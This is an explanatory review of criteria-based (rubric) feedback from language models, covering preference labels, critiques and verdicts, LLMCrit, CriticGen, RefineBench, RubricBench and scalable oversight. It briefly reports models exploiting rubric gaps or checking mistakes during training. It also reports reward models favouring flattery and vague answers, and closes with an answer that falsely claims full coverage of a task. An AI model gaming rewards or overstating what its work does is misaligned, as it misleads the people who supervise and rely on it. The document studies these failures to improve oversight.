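# Criteria-based feedback from language models: judging outputs against explicit rubrics, and whether it helps people supervise

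## Criteria, preference labels and the problem of supervising model output

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Before anyone can improve the model or rely on it, someone has to judge its output, usually by comparing two answers and picking the better one. In criteria-based feedback, someone instead lists what a good answer has to do, and a person or another language model checks the answer against each item. Each item is a criterion, a written standard that an output can meet or fail, such as "states the dose in milligrams". A rubric is a list of criteria for a task or a single prompt, often with a weight for each.

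*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they were meant to turn a marker's unspoken sense of quality into standards that other markers could apply. It defines a rubric's criteria as written in ordinary language, explicitly organised, divided into independent units, and open to separate, repeatable checks. It also classifies rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement, using a scale borrowed from education. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension, such as clarity, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no propositions. Usage in the field is looser. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lets a single criterion describe several performance levels, so a "rubric score" may be a count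 of criteria met in one study and an average of graded marks in another.

### Why training needs judgements of quality

The first stage of training teaches a language model to continue text, much of it from the web, rather than to act as an assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes giving the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. It produced the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and a series of dated news items. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave two sentences about George W. Bush and stopped. To train a model to respond in this second way, developers need some signal of which outputs are better.

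A program can supply the signal for a few kinds of task, such as by running code against tests or comparing a sum with the known result. No program can do that for a short story or a research plan, and developers cannot write a formula for what people want from one, so they collect people's choices instead. According to Lambert, this approach works as well as it does partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than producing a good one.

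The standard form of such a choice is the holistic preference label, a judgement that one output is better than another overall, with no reasons recorded. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the method that most later work follows or disputes. The researchers, at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for each prompt in a training set of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model to predict which output the contractors would prefer. A reward model gives an output a score that is used in training.

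People don't label anything in the last step. The model in training, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage. Labelers preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Anyone arguing for criteria has to account for how well preference labels worked without them.

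### What a preference label leaves out

Suppose a medicine leaflet reads: "Take one 500 mg tablet every six hours. Do not take more than four tablets in 24 hours." Someone pastes the text into a chat window and asks how much they can take in a day. A model replies:

> You can take one 500 mg tablet every six hours, day and night, to keep the relief steady. The maximum is six tablets in 24 hours. Noting the time of each one helps you keep count.

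A rival answer consists of two words, "Four tablets."

The longer reply is clear and considerate, but its number is wrong by two tablets. A labeler in a hurry could easily prefer it, and the label would record only that preference. Someone reading the label later couldn't tell whether the labeler missed the error or saw it but thought the other reply too curt to be useful. In *Let Me Teach You*, Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023) make the general point that ranking A above B gives little information about how good either one is or how to improve them. They add that the format hides any bias or disagreement behind the choice.

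Here are the same two answers against four criteria.

| Criterion | Longer answer | "Four tablets." |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the limit as four tablets in 24 hours | Not met | Met |
| States the dose in milligrams | Met | Not met |
| States the six-hour gap between doses | Met | Not met |
| Uses no unexplained medical terms | Met | Met |

With the checklist, a developer can see which line the longer answer failed, and a second reader can dispute that entry. But if every line counts equally, the longer answer scores three out of four and the correct one two out of four, so the total hides the dangerous mistake. Weights can fix this. If the line about the limit counts five times as much as any other, the longer answer gets 3 points out of 8 and the short one gets 6. But somebody has to choose that weight, and somebody had to read the leaflet properly to write the line about four tablets. If the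 rubric's author had made the same mistake as the model, the longer answer would have received full marks. The risk grows when a score becomes a training target. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites evidence that models in training may exploit gaps in a rubric or mistakes in checking, so a higher rubric score need not mean a better answer.

Some projects record why labelers preferred one output to another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a public collection of human preferences in which annotators justified each choice in one or two sentences. A keyword search found words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", in 49.4 per cent of these justifications. In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference, which set no such length limit, the justifications had more than twice as many characters and the share was 67.7 per cent. A keyword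 count is a crude measure, and the gap suggests that it partly reflects how much room annotators had to write. Still, a reward model trained only on the choices receives none of these reasons, whether they concern a false statement or a pleasant tone.

Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", but Lambert notes that developers still reduce this rating to a binary signal for the reward model. The standard training calculation, as described in the RLHF Book, depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so no particular score means that an answer is true. The chosen answer is often incorrect, since both answers may be wrong and one less wrong than the other.

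A reward model learns from tens of thousands of comparisons, so no single preference label matters much. If labelers usually penalise false statements, the model can learn to do the same without an explicit rule. This defence of preference labels seems right except where labelers share a bias, because more labels then reinforce it. Lambert lists several such biases, including a preference for long answers and for flattery.

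The reward model can also err even when the labelers judge well, because errors can arise in turning their choices into a score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a case in which most human evaluators preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the preference models (another name for reward models) scored a vague one that listed broad headings higher. The paper describes this as a common failure.

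*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) places rubrics between two older signals, preference rankings and automatic right-or-wrong checks. It describes rubrics as more detailed than rankings and usable where no program can mark an answer simply right or wrong.

### Critiques, verdicts and scores

Researchers call a language model a judge when it evaluates another model's output. A judge can return text, a decision or a number, and papers on feedback switch between these quickly, which can confuse newcomers.

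A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an output. For the tablet answer, it might read, "The leaflet's limit is four tablets in 24 hours, but the answer gives six." A critique is criteria-guided if the judge was given criteria and free-form otherwise. A verdict is the judge's decision on whether one output meets one criterion. In this example, the verdict on the tablet limit is "not met." A score is a number for the whole answer, which may be calculated by adding up verdicts or come directly from a reward model.

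Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to produce all of these kinds of output. One of their examples concerns a story about a king who does every job himself. Its last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve", a character in a video game. A fluent summary of the setting placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The yes-or-no label recorded that the summary contained a flaw. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. To get a number, the researchers divided the model's probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The yes-or-no question covered the whole summary, so it is coarser than a verdict on a single criterion.

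A model that judges answers accurately may still explain its verdicts poorly. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell flawed answers from sound ones with how well they could describe the flaws. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, and they concluded that large models may still have relevant knowledge that they do not express as critiques. A model can also write a persuasive critique of a sound answer.

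Shan and Shao describe binary checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and free text as expressive but hard to turn into the number that training needs. Borges and colleagues point to an old distinction in research on teaching between verification, which tells a student only whether an answer is right, and elaboration, which covers all other feedback. A verdict verifies one point, while a critique adds elaboration that a reader can act on.

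There is some direct evidence that discarding the text of feedback makes training less robust. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write short stories, using scores from a reward model of about the same strength. They updated the reward model from the assessments of a much stronger "expert". The reward model was much less robust when it learned only from the expert's numerical scores than when it learned from the expert's full written reasoning, meaning that the policy sooner reached the point where the reward model's scores kept rising while the expert's opinion of the stories fell. This is one result on one kind of writing, and it compares full feedback with numerical scores, not with preference labels.

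### Scalable oversight and two claims about criteria

Anyone who reads the leaflet twice can catch the error about the tablets. If the source were a trial transcript of several hundred pages, a careful labeler with an afternoon for the task could miss the same kind of mistake. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising model outputs that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided.

Saunders and colleagues warn that without such methods, if evaluators do not check carefully, training may reward answers that look good to them but are flawed in ways that exploit their biases. Much of the research concerns outputs too difficult for any human to judge, but Ye and Benton point out that oversight can also fail when a small group of experts can judge the outputs but has too many to review. A stand-in that copies the experts' judgement at scale could help with the volume, but not with outputs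 the experts cannot judge themselves.

Written criteria might help in both situations by breaking a judgement that nobody can make in one piece into small checks that a person, or a model acting for them, can make. This assumes that evaluating the assistance is easier than evaluating the original work, an assumption Saunders and colleagues state for their own method. They give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to confirm than to find. Only some criteria satisfy the assumption. A person can quickly check whether an answer "gives the limit as four tablets", but checking that "the legal argument is sound" is as hard as the task the criterion was supposed to simplify.

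The hope contains two claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

One claim is that criteria make a language model a better evaluator, and another is that they make a person a better supervisor. Researchers can test the first by comparing a model's decisions, with and without a rubric, against labels from trusted experts. Testing the second requires an experiment in which people evaluate outputs with and without criteria, and the experimenter has independent knowledge of how good the outputs are. Either claim could be true without the other. A model judge could reach expert accuracy while the person reading its scores simply trusts them and understands the work no better than before. A checklist could also help a lawyer review a contract even if no model applies it reliably.

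Some papers on oversight involve no human participants. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, Claude Opus 4.1, a strong language model, played the role of the human expert. This is a reasonable way to save resources, and the researchers are explicit about it, but the outcome is relevant to the claim about judges.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the claim about people. Practising lawyers evaluated answers to 30 legal tasks, both by scoring them against expert-written rubrics and by choosing between pairs. The researchers had generated the answers at three intended levels of quality, and they measured how well each method recovered the intended order, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Paired comparison averaged 0.908 and rubric scoring 0.150, and comparison took less than half the time. Language models used as graders showed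 the same pattern, which casts doubt on the claim about judges as well. The result depends on quality levels that the researchers created by varying the instructions to one model, and a different construction, or better rubrics, might narrow the gap. The lawyers also did not use the criteria while comparing, so the study doesn't show whether having them to hand would improve their choices.

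## How a model is prompted to give feedback criterion by criterion

The simplest way to make a language model apply criteria is to put them in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Someone who wants comments on a draft paper can paste in the draft, add a list of what a good introduction does, and ask where its introduction falls short. This is harder when the standards come from a handbook or style guide, which often presents them as running advice rather than a checklist. A model given a long list may also overlook some items or misapply those that require expertise.

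In *LLMCrit*, Yuan, Liu and Gallé (2024) designed a procedure to address both difficulties and tested it on seven language models. Those models date from 2023 and current ones are far more capable, so the comparisons between ways of prompting now matter more than the exact figures.

### From a style guide to a prompt

A person first chooses guidelines from an authoritative source. The researchers used Google's style guide for Python code and advice from the website Scribbr for the introductions of scientific papers. For posts on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people suggest ideas for stories, they used the forum's rules and writing tips along with Reddit's general policies.

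They divided each guideline into aspects, mostly following its existing sections. For example, the Python guide has a section on exception handling, which covers how a program should respond to errors. A language model, Claude 2, then drafted criteria for each aspect, and people refined the drafts and removed duplicates. One of the resulting criteria is that code should use Python's specific built-in error types where they fit, instead of a generic one. Besides existing guidelines, criteria can come from experts and from models that write their own.

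The researchers next produce demonstrations, which are worked examples that show the model a text and the feedback it should get. For an aspect with four criteria, they draw a random vector such as (1, 0, 1, 1), where 1 marks a criterion the text must meet and 0 marks one it must violate. Claude 2 alters existing human writing to match the vector, and a person corrects any mismatches. The researchers chose to start from human writing because, in early trials, models that invented the whole text made unnatural and simplistic mistakes. Claude 2 also drafts the feedback with the criteria in view, and experts correct factual errors and improve its structure.

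Finally, the model under test receives the text to review, one aspect with its criteria, and the demonstrations for that aspect. It writes feedback on that aspect alone, and the process repeats for the next one. A paper introduction has five aspects, so it gets five pieces of feedback. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers generated five versions of each piece and kept the one most similar to the others.

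Yuan and colleagues call this teaching a model to use criteria, but prompting leaves the model's weights (its parameters) unchanged, and without the criteria in the prompt the model behaves as it did before. Unlike fine-tuning a judge, which changes the weights, prompting lets anyone reword a criterion and see the effect on the next reply. The same criteria and demonstrations also work with any model that accepts a prompt of that length.

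### The experiment

The researchers ended up with 11 criteria for introductions, 47 for Python code and 25 for Reddit posts. For each task, they collected 100 texts and had Claude 2 rewrite 50 of them to break some of the criteria. The introductions came from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected.

Each of the three tasks used four models, including GPT-4. Each model was tested under four conditions. In Base, it received neither criteria nor demonstrations. In Crit, it received the guideline text for an aspect and the criteria extracted from it. In ICL (in-context learning), it received only demonstrations. In CrICL, it received the guideline text, the criteria and the demonstrations.

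Claude 2 graded the feedback in four layers. It first checked validity, which meant that the model had written feedback and not just repeated the criteria or given general writing advice. It then checked contextualization, which meant that the feedback was about the text under review and not, for example, a demonstration. For feedback that passed both checks, constructiveness was the share of criteria on which it offered a critique or suggestion. Helpfulness was the share of those criteria on which the comment could improve the text, so vague or factually wrong comments failed.

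Two researchers checked the grading on 300 samples for each layer. They agreed with each other 89.67 per cent of the time on helpfulness, the hardest layer, and when they agreed, Claude 2 matched them 88.53 per cent of the time. It matched them at least 94 per cent of the time on the other three layers.

Adding criteria raised constructiveness by 25.8 per cent on average and by as much as 44.6 per cent. GPT-4's comments also became more helpful in every task, while the other models' comments usually became slightly less helpful. But the models commented on so many more criteria that the total number of criteria addressed helpfully rose for every model in every task. The table gives some of these totals. Its second column gives the maximum possible total, which is the number of criteria multiplied by 100, the number of texts.

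| Task and model | Maximum | Base | Crit | ICL | CrICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions, GPT-4 | 1,100 | 542 | 983 | 666 | 656 |
| Introductions, Command | 1,100 | 349 | 435 | 117 | 130 |
| Reddit posts, GPT-4 | 2,500 | 589 | 1,267 | 904 | 873 |
| Python code, GPT-4 | 4,700 | 481 | 1,494 | 1,043 | 1,120 |
| Python code, Code Llama | 4,700 | 297 | 1,904 | 872 | 848 |

Demonstrations helped less than criteria and sometimes did harm. Command, a model from the company Cohere, addressed 349 criteria on introductions with no help and only 117 with demonstrations. Some models wrote feedback on the demonstration instead of the text under review, especially when the demonstrations were long, as they were for introductions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that totals were also low because the sample feedback included praise, and models that imitated it found fewer faults. Combining criteria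 with demonstrations usually produced a lower total than criteria alone, perhaps because the long examples drew attention away from the list.

The one advantage of demonstrations was that they spread helpful comments more evenly across the criteria on the code task, where the researchers looked at each criterion separately. Criteria alone gave the largest boost to points the model already tended to raise without them, so a checklist alone may be less useful for catching what a model habitually misses.

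### One criterion at a time or several together

Yuan and colleagues also tested how many criteria to put in a prompt. They used Reddit posts, where an aspect contains 4.2 criteria on average, and compared a prompt for each criterion with a prompt for each aspect. With single criteria, GPT-4 commented on 69.5 per cent of them, and 83.8 per cent of those comments were helpful. With a batch, it commented on 57.5 per cent, and 88.2 per cent of the comments were helpful. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all criteria that the feedback helpfully addressed:

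- Single: 0.695 × 0.838 ≈ 0.58
- Batch: 0.575 × 0.882 ≈ 0.51

The totals in the table can be used to check this arithmetic. The batch figure before rounding is 50.7 per cent, which gives 1,268 out of 2,500, one more than the table's total for GPT-4 on Reddit posts. At the single-criterion rate, GPT-4's total would have been about 1,455.

By the same multiplication, single criteria also do better than batches for the other three models, at least for feedback that passed the first two checks. But weaker models failed those checks more often when given only one criterion. LongAlpaca, a 13-billion-parameter model, produced valid feedback 78.5 per cent of the time with single criteria and 98.5 per cent with batches. That difference cancels most or all of its gain from single criteria.

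Yuan and colleagues prefer batches because they save time, with six prompts per post instead of 25, and their analysis found no significant change in overall performance. In their conclusion, they also call batches more effective. That fits the weaker models' validity scores, but GPT-4's feedback was valid every time with either method. For GPT-4, batching lost about one in eight of the criteria that single prompts helpfully addressed. This is a reasonable trade-off for quick comments on a forum post but a poor one for a safety check, where missing a fault does more harm than sending an extra request.

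This result comes from one task, but later work on verdicts found a similar effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two language models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric. In seven of eight settings, the judge was less accurate when it received the whole rubric in one call than when it received one criterion per call. The paper measured accuracy as agreement with the majority of three stronger models, not with people. The smaller judge, with 3 billion parameters, also became more lenient when criteria were batched, especially on those in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less, so batching may degrade the output of current frontier models less than it degraded GPT-4's.

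A likely cause is that each verdict becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a test of judges that can read images as well as text, gives this as the reason a judge that considers all the criteria in one pass is more likely to favour the same answer on each. This happened even though the prompt explicitly told the judge to keep the criteria separate. Human examiners have a similar weakness, the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the marks for individual qualities.

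Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, make one call per criterion the default in their grading software, citing the halo effect. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) later tested three inexpensive language models with separate calls and with one call covering all the criteria, on about 5,000 pairs of a text and a criterion that people had already judged. Separate calls raised the cost far less than the number of requests, partly because a provider can store and reuse the repeated part of a prompt. The second study's main question was whether cheaper classifiers could replace the language models, and the answer was the same with either method.

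### How much of the gain comes from the criteria

The jump from 481 to 1,494 on Python code looks like strong evidence for criteria. Much of it could have other causes.

In Base, GPT-4 wrote one piece of feedback for each file, and in Crit it wrote one for each of 14 aspects. On average, the single Base text helpfully addressed 4.8 criteria and each Crit text about 1.1. A reviewer who writes 14 pieces of feedback will address more issues than one who writes a single piece, with or without a list of criteria.

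The score also favours Crit because it counts coverage of the same criteria that the Crit prompt includes. If GPT-4 in the Base condition noticed a serious bug that no criterion mentioned, it got no credit. The result therefore shows that a model addresses the points on a list more often when it is given the list. This is useful to anyone who trusts the list, but it doesn't show that the feedback is better overall.

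The score also doesn't drop for a needless complaint unless the grader finds the comment vague or false. On introductions, GPT-4 with criteria made helpful comments on 983 of a possible 1,100 points, or 89 per cent. Half the introductions came from accepted papers, and Claude 2 had added faults to only half of the texts, so it is hard to believe that nearly nine in ten points needed a comment. On code, the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 1,904 to GPT-4's 1,494. Code Llama seems more likely to have commented on more things than to have been the better reviewer.

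The ICL condition, which used demonstrations, also produced one piece of feedback for each aspect, so the number of turns can't explain why GPT-4 scored 1,494 with criteria and 1,043 with ICL. But even without a list of criteria, ICL achieved more than half of the gain over Base on code and a little over a quarter on introductions.

ICL is still an imperfect control. Claude 2 had been given the criteria when it wrote the feedback in the demonstrations, so they conveyed some of the criteria indirectly. The demonstrations also made prompts longer, led some models to discuss the wrong text and may have encouraged praise, all of which could lower the ICL score for reasons unrelated to the missing criteria. Crit supplied the guideline text as well as the criteria, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better control would have asked for feedback on each aspect by name, with no criteria,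 guideline text or examples.

Claude 2 was also used for too many parts of the study. It helped write the criteria, the demonstrations and the altered test texts, graded the feedback, and was one of the models tested on code. The two researchers' check makes gross grading errors unlikely. It protects less against mistakes that the researchers and Claude 2 would both make, because the researchers followed the same grading instructions.

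Yuan and colleagues suggest that criteria-guided feedback could help people or models do tasks better, and that it might form part of scalable oversight. Their experiment didn't test either idea, because no person used the feedback to decide whether a paper or program was good, and no person or model used it to revise anything.

### When a model revises the answer

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds revision to the feedback, using two models. The first reads a question and an answer and writes a rubric for that pair, with about eight items on average. Each item describes what scores from 0 to 5 would mean for that answer. The second model takes one item at a time and produces a score, a reason for it, a suggestion and a rewritten answer. The suggestion must name a concrete edit, such as adding a step that rules out negative values before the conclusion.

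Unlike the models in LLMCrit, both of these were trained specifically for their tasks. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, based mostly on mathematics and reasoning problems. Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5, which left about 1.2 million examples for the second model.

Two human raters compared the tailored rubrics with a fixed list of nine general items for 240 question-answer pairs, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, the tailored rubrics scored 3.97 for relevance against 3.33 for the fixed list, and 4.24 against 4.03 for coverage of the answer's likely faults. The smaller gain in coverage suggests that a good general checklist already covers most kinds of mistake. Tailoring can make scores hard to compare, a drawback these ratings don't measure. The rubric changes with the answer, so two answers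 to the same question may be judged by different standards.

In the revision test, GPT-5 scored each answer against the same rubric item before and after the rewrite. The version of CriticGen built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, improved 73.17 per cent of answers and made 6.72 per cent worse. Qwen2.5-7B without CriticGen's training received the same rubric items and improved 69.49 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter model, also without this training, improved 73.79 per cent. Prompting alone seems to provide most of the ability to revise against a criterion.

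Du and colleagues also tested CriticGen with parts of the process removed. A version trained to write the score, reason and suggestion before the new answer improved 73.54 per cent of answers, while a version trained only to rewrite improved 62.35 per cent. Strangely, versions that lacked only the reason or only the suggestion did slightly worse than the rewrite-only version, at 60.48 and 61.57 per cent. Writing a critique before revising therefore appears to help when it includes both what is wrong and what to change. The test does not show whether the criteria help, because all of these versions received the rubric item.

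The evidence is weakened further because GPT-5 both supplied the training examples and judged whether the rewrites were better, so CriticGen may have learned to write what GPT-5 rewards. The test results give some reason for this worry. Training raised the correlation between the Qwen2.5-7B version's scores and the reference scores from 0.64 to 0.95 on test data made in the same way as the training data, but only from 0.752 to 0.756 on Feedback Bench, an outside test.

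GPT-5 also judged each rewrite on one item at a time, so a rewrite that fixed one point and broke another would still count as an improvement. Some of the questions were arithmetic problems with known answers, so counting how many wrong answers became right would have been more convincing.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares revision with and without criteria, which CriticGen does not. The researchers gave 34 models up to five turns at 1,000 problems in fields such as law and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. When told which items its last answer had failed, a model usually fixed them. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4 per cent by the fifth turn, a rise of 79.7 points. When the researchers asked for a revision without saying what was wrong, the models couldn't tell what to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gained only 1.8 points and finished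 near 31 per cent.

The effect is large, but the feedback and the final mark were based on the same checklist. The researchers also derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so a failed item could reveal part of the expected answer to the model. Someone supervising work they can't check unaided has no reference answer to build such a checklist from.

Zhang and colleagues took more care to keep the rubric out of the feedback. Their judge read the rubric and chose one to three improvement codes from a fixed list of eight. In a separate call that didn't include the rubric, it turned those codes into advice for the model that had written the answer. After one revision, average scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The researchers didn't compare the revised answers with unaided second attempts, so they can't say how much the advice itself contributed. The final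 grader also used the same rubric as the judge, though it was a different model.

A small demonstration by Rao and Callison-Burch indicates how much the choice of grader can matter. They had Llama 3.1 8B write peer reviews of ten papers, graded the reviews against ten criteria, and gave the criteria the reviews failed to another model, which rewrote Llama's instructions. The average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for instructions an expert had prepared. With a second model as grader and a fresh set of reviews, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.74, and the expert's instructions scored higher, at 0.78.

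## Where criteria come from and how good model-written ones are

A model can check only the criteria it receives, so someone has to choose them. Yuan and colleagues took theirs from style guides and forum rules, but most requests to a language model aren't covered by guidelines like these. Developers can pay experts to write criteria for each prompt, or have a model infer them from the instruction, from pairs of better and worse answers, or from experts' comments on drafts.

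### Criteria that experts write for each prompt

The best-known example is *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 distinct criteria, roughly ten per conversation. Criteria can carry negative points, so an answer can lose marks for harmful advice.

GPT-4.1, a language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, rather than the physicians. On a subset of the criteria, its verdicts agreed with physicians' verdicts about as well as the physicians' verdicts agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a model can apply criteria like these, but it doesn't show whether other physicians would have written the same criteria.

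Having people write these rubrics is expensive, because each rubric fits only one conversation and the training runs described earlier used tens of thousands of prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *OpenRubrics*, give this expense as the reason to have models write the criteria instead.

### Criteria that a model writes from the instruction

The easiest method is to show a model the instruction and ask what a good answer would have to do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical prompt for this, in which the model has to look for explicit constraints, implied ones, matters of style and things to avoid, then sort the resulting checks by importance. The prompt's worked example is a request for five concise bullet points on the benefits of hydration, with no brand names. The checks include whether the answer has exactly five points and mentions no brands.

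The model writes these criteria before it sees any answer, so it can't tailor them to favor one. But it has to predict how answers will go wrong, which is easy when the instruction asks for a specific number of something and much harder when a requirement is unstated. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a walking tour for elderly visitors, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them.

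### Criteria inferred from better and worse answers

Showing a model which of two answers people preferred takes some of the guesswork out of writing criteria. Liu and colleagues give a language model the instruction, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and ask for criteria that explain the difference. In one example, the instruction is to put "I was delighted to hear from you" into the negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The model derives one hard rule from this pair, to rewrite the sentence in the negative, and two principles, to keep the original's intent and to keep its grammatical structure. Hard rules come straight from the instruction. The comparison helps most with principles, which describe more general qualities.

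The same model then judges the pair again using the new rubric. If it doesn't choose the preferred answer, the researchers discard the rubric. They used the surviving rubrics to train Qwen3-8B to write criteria from an instruction alone, and trained a second copy as the judge. Together, the two trained models averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy across ten tests of preference judgement, compared with 57.7 per cent for the untrained model when it wrote its own criteria and judged with them. Because the judge was trained too, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better criteria.

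The filter also passes useless rubrics when the judge would have picked the preferred answer without them, which happens most of the time on easy pairs. It can pass a criterion that justifies a bad preference, too. If labelers chose an answer because it was long, "covers the topic in detail" will predict their choice. For the scientific and medical questions, the researchers used two reward models, rather than people, to pick the best and worst answers.

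*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar method to image generation and editing. A model that can read images proposes five rubrics for each labelled pair, and a separate check tests whether judging by each one reproduces the human preference. The model revises rubrics that fail and drops those it can't repair. A language model then merges the remaining rubrics into one for the whole task, which goes into the judge's prompt without further training. OpenRubrics, by contrast, produces a new rubric for every instruction.

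With the merged rubric, three judges agreed with human preferences more often on all four test sets, by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, the smallest judge, improved the most, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved the least. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judges had already learned what people like and lacked only a structured way to apply it. But the criteria came from labelled human choices, so they may have supplied information the judges lacked.

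### Criteria inferred from comments on drafts

Teachers, editors and research supervisors comment on drafts for years without writing down their standards. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover those standards from the comments. A language model first reads commented drafts and writes an initial rubric. For each criterion, the rubric describes when it applies, what concern to raise, how it differs from similar criteria, and what a typical comment looks like.

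The researchers then test how well the rubric predicts the expert's comments. The model receives a new passage that the expert commented on, writes the comment it expects, and lists the criteria it used. Another call compares the prediction with the real comment and scores the prediction from 0 to 10. A further call revises the rubric, using each mismatch and the criteria that led to it to determine whether to add a missing concern, split a vague criterion or merge two that overlap. The researchers repeat this cycle ten times and keep the version of the rubric that does best on a separate set of comments.

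For research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. The first version covered missing citations and research questions that were too broad. Later versions added items such as literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Eight of the nine items describe faults, as expected, since the rubric records what a reviewer objected to. Standards that every draft met would rarely come up in the reviewer's comments.

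Across nine tasks, the average prediction score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 after refinement. Showing the model the three most similar past comments gave 3.97. But only two of the tasks, research proposals and student essays, used comments written by people. The average gain over no rubric was about 0.6 points on those two and about 2.4 on the other seven. In those seven, a language model had produced the drafts and comments from an existing rubric, so the method had a definite list to recover. A real reviewer's habits may not reduce to a list so easily. A language model also did all the scoring, and the model predicting the comments was always told which passage to comment on, though choosing the passage is a large part of a reviewer's skill.

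### Testing model-written criteria against human ones

A rubric can look sensible and still favour the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how often this happens. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference collections, each with a human label for the better answer. General chat makes up 36.5 per cent of the pairs, coding and science about 24 per cent each, and instruction following and safety the rest.

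Each pair comes with a human-written rubric of two to ten yes-or-no items, usually four to six. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer merged the two lists and kept only the criteria on which the annotators agreed.

The experiment tests the same judge under three conditions. In the first, it picks the better answer without a rubric. In the second, it writes a rubric from the instruction and then applies it. In the third, it applies the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge chose the answer people preferred. The last column is the rubric gap, the accuracy lost when model-written criteria replace human ones.

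| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric | Rubric gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

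GPT-5.1 gained 3.1 points from its own rubric and 31.4 from the human one. The judge, the answers and the checking procedure stayed the same, so the difference must come from the criteria. The gap is much the same for GPT-4o-mini as for far more capable models. Being better at reasoning about an answer apparently doesn't make a model much better at choosing the criteria for judging it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the models more computing time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per instruction instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.8 per cent. Gemini-3-Flash stayed at around 57 per cent however many it wrote. Asking the models to revise their rubrics didn't help either. Over two rounds of revision, Gemini-3-Flash went from 58.0 to 58.6 and back to 58.2 per cent, while GPT-4o-mini got slightly worse each time. With only two items drawn at random from the human rubric,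 however, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4 per cent, well above any of its scores with its own full list, and with eight it reached 85.3.

### What model-written criteria leave out

One of the instructions is to write Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB's query format and can "handle all the cases." No program of reasonable length can do that, so the human-written rubric requires an answer to state that full coverage is unrealistic, specify which queries it supports, and provide code for them.

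The model-written rubric treated "all cases" in the request as a literal requirement. It also required particular software libraries and a particular programming pattern, neither of which the user had mentioned. One of the two answers presented a partial converter as handling everything, while the other explained the problem and offered a limited version. The human rubric favoured the honest answer, but the model-written rubric favoured the one that made the false claim.

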